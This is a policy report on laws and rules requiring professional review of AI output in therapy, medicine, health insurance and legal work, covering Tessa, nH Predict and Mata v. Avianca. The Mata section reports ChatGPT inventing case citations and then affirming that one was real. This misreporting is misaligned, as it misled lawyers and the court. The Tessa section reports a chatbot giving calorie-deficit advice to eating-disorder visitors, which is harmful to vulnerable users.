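The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* reserves therapy for licensed professionals and limits how they may use AI. Its definition of therapy includes services that "improve" a person's mental health, which could cover a course on managing stress. This broad definition makes the exemption for public self-help materials and educational resources important, but the exemption applies only if they "do not purport to offer therapy". A recorded breathing exercise on a public website clearly qualifies. A chatbot that spends an hour responding to one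 person's grief is harder to call a material or a resource, and the legislature did not explain how to classify it. The exemption for peer support does not cover the chatbot, because it applies to people with lived experience of mental illness or recovery from substance use.

Rules based on a company's claims about its product are easy to enforce, because an official can read an advertisement without testing the software. But a company can satisfy these rules with careful wording even if its model generates answers that discuss a user's illness. The FDA partly prevents this for products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure by considering their on-screen outputs and alerts as well as their labels.

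### A working test

Anthropic's list of medical acts and the FDA's disqualifying features suggest a test for individual answers, which has to consider what the model wrote and to whom. An answer is healthcare if it names or treats a condition in the user, interprets their symptoms or test results, or changes a treatment. A qualified person should review any such answer, whatever the product's label or disclaimer says. A general remark that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes does not count as naming a condition, because it does not suggest that the user has diabetes.

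Telling a user to keep the bedroom dark and get up at the same time each day is wellness advice, even if the user has described their own bad habits. Suppose another user writes that they have lain awake most nights for four months. Telling them that they have chronic insomnia is a diagnosis. Telling them to spend only five and a half hours in bed each night prescribes a treatment called sleep restriction, which can leave people too drowsy to drive. Both conversations are about sleep, so a filter that sorts by topic would treat them alike.

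Diet is harder to classify because food can change the effect of a drug. Advice to eat a balanced diet is wellness advice, and the FDA allows a product to claim that such a diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. But a meal plan for someone who injects insulin can change what their dose does. If the plan halves the carbohydrate in their dinner and they inject the usual dose, their blood sugar can fall low enough to make them lose consciousness. Such a plan counts as changing a treatment, even if it never mentions insulin.

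A stress tip and a treatment for depression can use the same words. "Take a half-hour walk every morning" is wellness advice for a worker facing a busy month. For someone who describes weeks of hopelessness and asks how to overcome it, the walk becomes part of a treatment for depression, and suggesting it as a replacement for an antidepressant could be dangerous. A reviewer or filter that sees only the reply cannot tell these cases apart.

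The FDA now lets some wellness products show clinical measurements such as blood pressure, as well as activity data such as step counts. Its policy expressly covers wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without entering the body, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). Makers must validate any figures that resemble clinical ones, and must not offer the device as a substitute for an authorised monitor. The device may display a message that seeing a professional may be helpful, but it may not name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal.

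Under the working test, a chatbot that tells someone 158 over 96 is stage 2 hypertension has interpreted the reading, so a clinician should review its answer. A watch that only displays the reading has not interpreted it, but the wearer can easily copy the reading into a chatbot. Under the FDA's limits on notifications, a wearer with dangerously high blood pressure may get the same mild suggestion as one whose reading is slightly raised, because a more urgent message could take the watch out of the wellness category.

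### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reported that university researchers built it to deliver Body Positive, a programme meant to prevent eating disorders, not treat them. The programme consisted of eight ten-minute conversations. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* describes it as effective at reducing concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the researchers wrote a decision tree of answers, and in February 2022 NEDA began offering Tessa to visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to those thought to have one.

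Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative component that could compose new answers. In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. She told Michigan Public, in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), that Tessa said she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

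NEDA and Cass apologised but disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive said the charity had not known about the generative component and would not have approved it, but Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it. The upgrade may not explain every fault. In October 2022 NEDA had passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose healthy snacks over chips. Cass blamed scripted text, but a leader of the original research team denied writing it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who told Tessa "I hate my appearance" and said they had no friends, to which Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

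The evidence that Tessa gave unsuitable advice is strong, but neither Michigan Public nor The Wall Street Journal identifies a user it injured. Maxwell was trying out the chatbot, as were many of the people who visited the site after news reports about the helpline.

Tessa's dieting advice would count as wellness under the working test. It named no condition, interpreted no symptoms and changed no treatment, and the FDA lists help with weight-loss goals among its wellness claims. Maxwell herself said that the figures might sound benign to most people. The advice was dangerous because of its audience, since an eating-disorder charity can expect some of its visitors to be ill, whatever group its chatbot is meant for. The test should therefore also deny the exemption when the deployer knows, or has good reason to expect, that the recipient has a condition that makes ordinary advice dangerous.

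### The bromide poisoning

The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide also began with a question about diet. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe his case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The man had read about the harms of table salt, found advice only on cutting sodium, and decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After three months on bromide, he came to hospital believing his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. He spent three weeks in hospital, recovered, and was still stable without antipsychotics two weeks after he left.

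The laboratory result leaves little doubt that the patient was poisoned, but the evidence for ChatGPT's part in it is his own account. Eichenberger and colleagues think that what he read about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer also included bromide. It came with a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. That model is now long out of date. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

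The working test would probably not have sent this question to a clinician, because a man with no known illness was asking about a nutrient, or perhaps only about a chemical. Asking whether he meant to eat the substitute might have prevented the poisoning, as might software that blocks suggestions to swallow toxic substances. No clinician reviews a consumer chatbot's answers on any subject, so the wellness exemption did not cause the harm.

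### Vulnerable users

Critics of topic-based exemptions argue that advice suitable for most people can still harm a large minority. Monika Ostroff, whose charity received the snack advice, told Michigan Public that it made no difference whether a script or a generative model produced such language, because it harms huge numbers of people every day. A rule that depends on what users disclose would also fail to protect many of these people. KFF Health News quoted a psychologist who helped build Tessa as saying that only 20% of people with eating disorders get formal help. Some of the others may have no diagnosis to disclose, and some would hide one to get a diet plan.

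Defenders of the exemption can use the same figure. If four in five people with an eating disorder get no formal help, holding back every automated answer until a professional has read it would remove one of the few kinds of help they can easily reach. Some evidence suggests this help works. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, a randomised trial among people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, found small to moderate improvements in mental health. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction during six months of ordinary use, but a user survey cannot show that the chatbot caused any improvement.

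These results come from scripted chatbots, so they are weak evidence for letting a generative model advise the same people. Specialists can check every answer in a script once, before launch, which takes far less work than reading each reply. This suits a fixed course on body image but cannot work for a model that writes a new answer each time.

The argument that there are too many conversations to review is also weaker for specialised services. Nearly 70,000 people used NEDA's helpline in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. If each had one conversation with a chatbot and a reviewer spent ten minutes on it, the work would take six or seven full-time staff. A charity might struggle to pay them, but the number is realistic, unlike the thousands that a general fitness app would need. So the exemption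 is easier to defend for a service for the general public than for one aimed at people with a particular illness.

### Noticing the change within a conversation

A general service cannot know in advance who is vulnerable, but its software can check for signs. A user might ask for quick dinners, then for dinners under 300 calories, and then mention fainting at work. The software would apply the working test to each draft answer using everything the user had written, so the mention of fainting would affect how it handled the next recipe request. If a draft crossed into healthcare, the software would hold it back, explain why and pass the conversation to a professional. If the danger seemed immediate, it would direct the user to emergency help.

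Adding a suggestion to see a doctor is not enough. Cass's chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa's weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider, but Tessa still gave the user a calorie target.

Detection would let professionals handle only a small share of conversations, but the software would miss some people who need a professional and flag others who do not. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 people who ask an app about dieting have an eating disorder. A detector that flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else would refer 180 people with an eating disorder and 490 without one. Professionals would handle 670 conversations instead of 10,000, but 20 people with an eating disorder would still get a diet plan. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer of them, but would send more healthy users to wait for a professional they do not need.

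Some rules restrict the use of AI to screen messages for signs of despair. An Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which could prevent them from screening clients' messages this way. A public self-help app that falls outside the law could use the same software. Anthropic also prohibits systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

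A referral also works only if someone is available to take it. When Maxwell tested Tessa, NEDA was closing the helpline whose staff and volunteers could have taken over the conversation.

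## Rules for medical care, therapy and health insurance

When an AI system diagnoses, treats or helps decide whether an insurer will pay, statutes can apply in addition to the AI company's terms. In the United States, the legal effect of professional review differs from law to law. In Illinois, an AI-drafted treatment plan is lawful if a therapist approves it. In California, a clinic can omit the notice that AI generated a message if a clinician has read the message, and only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Under federal law, some software is exempt from medical device regulation if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

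### Illinois: a review condition beside a ban

Illinois's therapy act, in force since August 2025, requires professional review for some uses of AI and bans another. A licensed professional may not let AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The professional also may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", and the act has no exception for communication that a therapist has reviewed.

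Therapeutic communication means any spoken, written or non-verbal exchange in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. The legislature's examples include reassuring a person in distress and working with a client on treatment goals.

Suppose a therapist is treating a man who has panic attacks on crowded trains. The therapist is allowed to have software draft a plan of gradual exposure, starting with one stop at a quiet hour, and to use the plan after reading and approving it. But the therapist is not allowed to let the software text the man to talk him through an attack on the platform, even if the therapist wrote the software's instructions and reads the whole exchange that evening.

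Approving each text before it goes out would probably not help either, because Illinois therapists may use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and a message containing therapeutic advice is neither. A therapist could argue that the AI no longer interacts "directly" with the client if a person sends every message, but the limit on permitted uses would still apply. Therapists in Illinois therefore seem unable to use the arrangement that hospitals use for patient-portal messages when the reply contains therapeutic advice.

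There is a practical case for treating plans and conversations differently. A plan can wait a day for the therapist to read it, but a person having a panic attack cannot wait for someone to approve each sentence. Review of a live conversation would either make it too slow to be useful or become a formality. Oddly, though, the ban puts the strictest rule where a professional is closest at hand. A clinic may not offer patients on its waiting list a therapeutic chatbot, even a scripted one like those that have shown modest benefits in trials, while a public website may offer similar material under the self-help exemption.

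Under the act, clients must receive written notice and give consent before AI assists with a session that the therapist records or transcribes. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The act does not require notice or consent when AI proposes a treatment plan based on an unrecorded session, so a client may never learn that the plan came from software.

The act is unclear about physicians. Its definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, then adds any other authorised professional "except for a physician". The limits on using AI bind only licensed professionals, so a psychiatrist can apparently use a chatbot that a psychiatric nurse may not. But the act also forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, which, taken literally, would stop psychiatrists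 from offering therapy at all. The legislature more likely meant to leave physicians to their own licensing law, although it did not write that into the act.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The legislature did not specify whether each message is a separate violation, so the maximum total penalty for a chatbot that sends thousands of messages is unclear.

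### Therapy laws in other states

*State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app maker veisund, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots by late October 2026. Rhode Island adopted the Illinois structure almost word for word in June 2026, including limits on letting AI make therapeutic decisions or set treatment plans. Vermont passed its own version the same month. Both states, like Illinois, prohibit offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it.

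Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, mainly restricts companies. They may not imply that an AI system is a therapist or doctor, or offer one "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Hiring psychologists to review a therapy chatbot's answers therefore does not make it lawful in Nevada. Clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and the state can fine violators up to $15,000 per violation.

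Tennessee and Utah require less, and neither state's chatbot law requires a clinician to check the advice. Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred anyone from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. A company there can comply by changing its advertisement without changing the chatbot. Utah permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. It also bans companies from selling what users type.

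Counts of these laws differ because people disagree about what to include. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado and Maine but leaves out Utah, which regulates the chatbots without banning them. Moen's list may lack Colorado and Maine because he included only laws that he could read on an official source.

### California's vetoed therapy bill

California's legislature tried to rely more on professional review, and less on bans, than Illinois does. Senate Bill 903 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

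The final text of the bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk with patients therapeutically, produce diagnoses and treatment plans, detect emotions, and screen people for therapy, but only with "review and approval by a licensed professional". It counted psychiatrists as licensed professionals, which avoided the puzzle in Illinois. The bill had become more permissive as it advanced. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026) analysed the April version, which banned emotion detection outright.

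A therapeutic chatbot could also have talked with patients without professional review if the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. One test of the product would have replaced a check on each message. This exception fits awkwardly with the bill's stated aim. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, said in a press release from his office that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but could not be the professional.

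The bill did not state when the professional's review had to happen or what they had to read. This poses little difficulty for a treatment plan, which a therapist can read before using. For a live conversation, "review and approval" might have meant checking every message, or approving the chatbot once before any patient used it. A licensing board would have had to choose between these very different safeguards.

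Screening caused the most trouble. Without a professional's prior approval, AI could have given someone a standard questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a professional, but it could not have used the score to judge how urgently the person needed help. For example, software could have reported that a patient scored 14 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, but a professional would have had to approve the conclusion that the patient should be seen within a week.

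Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the need for direct approval of routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited further work on protecting professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements.

His objection has some merit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Mental health professionals* (2026) described an overburdened mental health system, and a clinician who approves routine screening results has less time for patients. But a screening error can leave a suicidal person at the back of a queue, and the error may go unnoticed until it is too late. The legislature could have addressed both concerns by letting software move people up the queue without review, while requiring a professional to approve any decision to make them wait. That would resemble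 Anthropic's exemption for decisions wholly in a person's favour.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Both chambers passed the bill by more than that, but GovBuddy notes that overrides are rare.

### What counts as review, and whether a clinician can disagree

Illinois did not define review, and neither did SB 903. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to define it in draft legislation that it posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Approving a template or reading a weekly sample of answers would not meet that standard.

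The Utah draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system might suggest a diagnosis, but it takes no clinical action until a provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system may act first and have a provider check afterwards, as long as it follows an approved protocol. An integrated and autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The review a product gets would therefore determine which rules apply to it, but not every product would need review. The office describes the draft as "not set in stone". Utah has already let an AI system renew prescriptions in a pilot.

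Even a precise definition does little good if the reviewer cannot safely reject the output. Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, which requires Californian health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision-support software informs care. The bill also bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licence holders. But on the day he vetoed SB 903, he also vetoed Assembly Bill 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding such software. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the bill would make the Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise.

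That is a reasonable objection to the choice of enforcer, but it leaves a gap in doctors' protection. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic tool may measure how often its doctors depart from the tool's suggestions. AB 1979 requires the hospital to respect a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who loses shifts after frequently overriding the tool must rely on older employment and professional rules for protection. SB 903 would have shielded therapists from discipline for faults they could not control in a tool their employer required, and would have made the employer responsible for deploying the tool lawfully.

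### Review instead of a notice

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, encourages clinicians to review AI-written messages but does not require it. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to or speak with patients about their health, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

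A clinic can therefore send a patient unreviewed AI advice about a rash if it includes the notice and contact instructions, or have a nurse read the advice first and send it without them. The exemption makes sense if a clinician who adopts a draft becomes its author, as a doctor does with a letter a secretary typed. It also gives busy clinics a reason to pay for review, because some patients may trust a message less if it carries an AI label.

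AB 3030 sets no minimum standard for reading and reviewing, so a hurried review removes the notice just as a careful one does. If a nurse skims a draft and misses a wrong dose, the patient also loses the label that might have made them check it. Lawmakers could have avoided this weakness by requiring a notice that AI drafted the message and a named clinician approved it.

Anthropic's terms require a clinic that uses Claude for individual medical advice to have a professional review the advice and to tell the patient about the AI. A California clinic must therefore disclose the AI even when professional review exempts it from disclosure under state law.

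### Review of records in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI to suggest a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record. They must review all records created with AI, in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also stay within the scope of their licence and tell patients that they use AI in this way. Penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, and the largest are for knowingly misusing health information for financial gain.

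A duty to review medical records does not by itself require the review to happen before the patient hears the software's advice. Suppose that software listens to an appointment and writes a note listing a penicillin allergy that the patient never mentioned. A doctor who reads the note that evening can delete the error before it affects later prescriptions. But if the software also suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor repeated it during the appointment, the patient has already heard it by the time of the evening review. Ordinary standards of care still require the doctor to consider the suggestion before repeating it.

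The duty is still valuable because an error in a record can mislead every clinician who later opens it. In Texas, a doctor must also tell the patient when AI suggested a diagnosis, even if the doctor has checked it carefully. A California doctor who checks an AI-written message need not disclose the AI.

### Refusals by health insurers

Before paying for an expensive scan or a long hospital stay, an insurer often decides whether the care is medically necessary, a process called utilisation review. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision.

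The law is more specific than most about what the review must cover. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software that assists the process must also use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data. If a surgeon requests 14 days of rehabilitation after a hip replacement, and a program finds that similar patients stayed for nine, the insurer cannot cut the stay to nine days on that basis. A clinician must consider whether this patient needs longer, for example because they live alone up three flights of stairs.

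The ban on denying, delaying or modifying care suggests that software may approve requests by itself, which Anthropic's terms also allow when a clinician has ordered the care. But the law reserves "a determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval is arguably one. Patients have little reason to challenge an approval, so the ambiguity matters mainly to cautious insurers.

The rule does not cover refusals made for reasons other than medical necessity, such as when the policy excludes the treatment or the doctor's office left a form incomplete. Under this law, software that wrongly classifies a request as excluded could therefore refuse care without a clinician's involvement, with the same effect on the patient as a refusal based on medical necessity.

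Some states have similar rules. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal based on medical necessity individually, using independent judgement. Texas Senate Bill 815 goes further and bars an automated system from making an adverse decision even "partly". That word makes the rule hard to apply when a doctor refuses care after reading a program's prediction, because the prediction may have contributed to the decision. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the doctor would have reached the same decision from the patient's records alone.

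State rules also leave many patients out. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Medicare itself requires these plans to have a physician or other professional with appropriate expertise review any refusal based on medical necessity before issuing it. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare added that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care on that prediction alone.

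### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit about AI and refused care concerns Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The tool compared each patient with a database of about six million others. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors still considered necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family paid for about a year of care after the insurer stopped.

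The plaintiffs alleged that the tool had an error rate above 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. This is weak evidence about the tool's overall accuracy, because the complaint estimated that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and they may have had the clearest cases. The reversals are better evidence about the review before the refusal. If they were as common as alleged, somebody approved many refusals that a closer review found to be wrong.

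UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps staff, families and care providers plan, and that physicians decide according to Medicare's criteria. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that report is accurate, staff were formally allowed to disagree with the tool but had a strong reason not to. Requiring only that a physician approve the final refusal would not address this pressure, because the case file the physician reads may already reflect it.

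In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken that promise. The ruling still gives insurers a reason to be careful about advertising human review, since a patient may be able to enforce the promise where no AI statute gives them a right to sue.

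### Decision-support software and the FDA

Federal device law asks whether a professional could review a recommendation, not whether anyone did. Congress set the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA authorisation, if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
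- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

A program that advises a rheumatologist to lower a patient's methotrexate dose can qualify for the exemption if it shows the patient's latest kidney results, points out that they have worsened and links to the relevant guideline. The doctor can then check the reasoning and disagree. The program cannot qualify if it shows only the new dose, because the doctor must either trust it or work out the dose from the patient's record. A program that sends the same advice straight to the patient cannot qualify either, however well it explains the advice,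 because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

The FDA also does not treat review as independent if the professional has no time to do it, so a program that warns of an immediate stroke or a life-threatening infection is normally still regulated as a medical device. This is sensible because a nurse responding to an alarm will act before reading the evidence behind it.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance on the test. The agency previously held that software giving a professional one specific recommendation, rather than several options, fell outside the exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change removes a possible incentive for developers to add poor alternatives just to make a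 list, but a doctor who sees one answer may be less likely to think of others.

Language models make the condition about independent review harder to apply. A model can write a fluent justification for a wrong recommendation, and the justification may not describe how the model reached that recommendation. A doctor can still check the facts and guidelines that the justification cites. The test should therefore be whether the program gives the doctor enough evidence to reach a conclusion without the model. Links to laboratory results and source documents provide this evidence better than a paragraph of explanation.

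The exemption's main limitation is that a maker can qualify through the program's design alone. Nobody has to check that doctors open the links, and the simulation in which most participants missed planted errors suggests that many would not. But requiring FDA authorisation for every program that summarises a guideline would delay useful tools, and the doctor remains responsible for the decision.

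Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, argues for more attention to the AI product itself. *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports his description of an AI agent as "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He therefore wants independent checks of companies' promotional claims and attention to the conditions in which people use the agent. His argument is strongest for systems that order tests or change prescriptions themselves, because a faulty product can repeat a wrong dose for thousands of patients, while a doctor who misses a wrong dose affects one.

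### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Timing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act, treatment plans | AI generates a therapeutic recommendation or plan | Licensed therapist | Not specified; approval is a condition of use | Up to $10,000 per violation if nobody reviews it |
| Illinois therapy act, therapeutic communication | AI interacts directly with a client | None; review does not lift the ban | Not applicable | Up to $10,000 per violation |
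| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a message about a patient's health | Licensed or certified health care provider | Before sending, to avoid the notice | Review removes the duty to include an AI notice and contact instructions |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or treatment suggestions | The practitioner | No deadline before advice reaches the patient | $5,000 to $250,000 per violation |
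| California SB 1120 | Insurer would deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary | Physician or other competent licensed professional | Before the decision | State regulators can act against the insurer; a health plan's wilful violation is a crime |
| Medicare Advantage rule | Plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Physician or other professional with appropriate expertise | Before the plan issues the refusal | Medicare can penalise the plan |
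| Federal decision-support test | Software gives clinical recommendations to a professional | The professional who uses it | Must be possible before the professional relies on it | Software that meets all four conditions is not a medical device |

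## Rules for legal advice and court documents

The duty to review AI's legal work comes mainly from older rules about lawyers, whereas legislatures wrote most of the recent health rules with AI in mind. A lawyer who uses AI must check the result because the lawyer is responsible for whatever reaches the client or the court. A company that sells legal advice without a licence may break the law even if the advice is correct, so it has a reason to have a lawyer approve what its software writes.

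### What a lawyer must check

Formal Opinion 512 (2024) of the American Bar Association (ABA) applies the ABA's model rules of conduct to generative AI. Most US states have adopted those rules in some form, but the opinion is advisory because each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules. The opinion relies mainly on the duties of competence and supervision. Competence means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably requires, including a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do. Supervision means a firm's managers must set clear policies on AI, train their staff and make reasonable efforts to ensure everyone follows professional rules. A partner may therefore be at fault for letting a paralegal send out a chatbot's letter unread, even if the partner never used the chatbot.

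The amount of checking the ABA expects depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks a model for ideas may need to verify little, because the lawyer will decide which ideas to pursue. A lawyer who needs summaries of several hundred contracts can test the tool on a smaller batch by comparing its summaries with the contracts. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read every remaining contract. For a court document, however, the lawyer must review the citations and analysis, and correct any misstatement, misleading argument or failure to mention a controlling authority. The ABA does not let lawyers rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims.

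The ABA also accepts lighter checking of tools designed for legal work, but only if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives good grounds for trusting it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Newer systems probably do better, but a lawyer cannot know how much better without testing them.

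### Information, forms and individual advice

US states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, but they define it differently. Filling in forms is harder to classify than giving general information or individual advice. In *The Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), Florida's Supreme Court allowed Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service, to sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written. The court barred her from telling them which forms they needed or how best to complete them.

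The same distinction applies to software. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court found that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence in California. The program went well beyond typing, because it decided where each piece of a customer's information belonged on the forms and which property the customer should claim as exempt from creditors. A program that follows fixed rules may therefore break a state's licensing law even if Anthropic's terms don't require a reviewer.

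Suppose a woman receives a court summons over an old credit card debt. A web page that explains how to answer a summons provides information. A program that copies her name and case number into a form she has chosen does clerical work. A chatbot that reads the summons and tells her to argue that the lender sued too late gives individual advice. She needs this advice most, but it is what a company is least likely to be allowed to sell without a lawyer.

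Texas is more permissive, and since 1999 has excluded software from its definition of legal practice if the product states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In England and Wales, almost anyone may give legal advice for a fee, except on immigration. Parliament reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. An English company can therefore sell a chatbot's opinion on a tenancy dispute, which a company in many US states could not do.

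A federal court in Illinois is considering how these rules apply to a general chatbot. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegations about Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the claim, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. Nippon alleges that she then turned to ChatGPT. The insurer wants the court to hold OpenAI liable for practising law without a licence. The case was still pending in October 2026.

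Nippon relies on a statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practising law. Kalish thinks a 1917 Illinois act is the more obvious fit. That act bans corporations from providing legal services to customers, so a company's legal chatbot may be unlawful even if a lawyer employed by the company reads each answer. The safer arrangement is for a law firm to use the software and take on the client itself.

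### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York penalised two lawyers and their firm for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury on an international flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline set by treaty. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked it for supporting cases, and he cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

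Schwartz should have checked the cases. He knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision, and he looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, but could not find it. He could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document, which made LoDuca responsible for it too. LoDuca read none of the cases. He told the judge that he "was basically looking for a flow" and for serious grammatical errors. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, although he knew Schwartz did not normally work in federal court.

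LoDuca and Schwartz then had several chances to correct the mistake. Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases, but LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he signed a statement that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts of the invented cases attached. ChatGPT had replied to Schwartz that *Varghese*, one of those cases, was real.

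Judge Kevin Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 and ordered them to send his decision to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake cases. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted the problem. In a separate decision, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

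### Ayinde v Haringey

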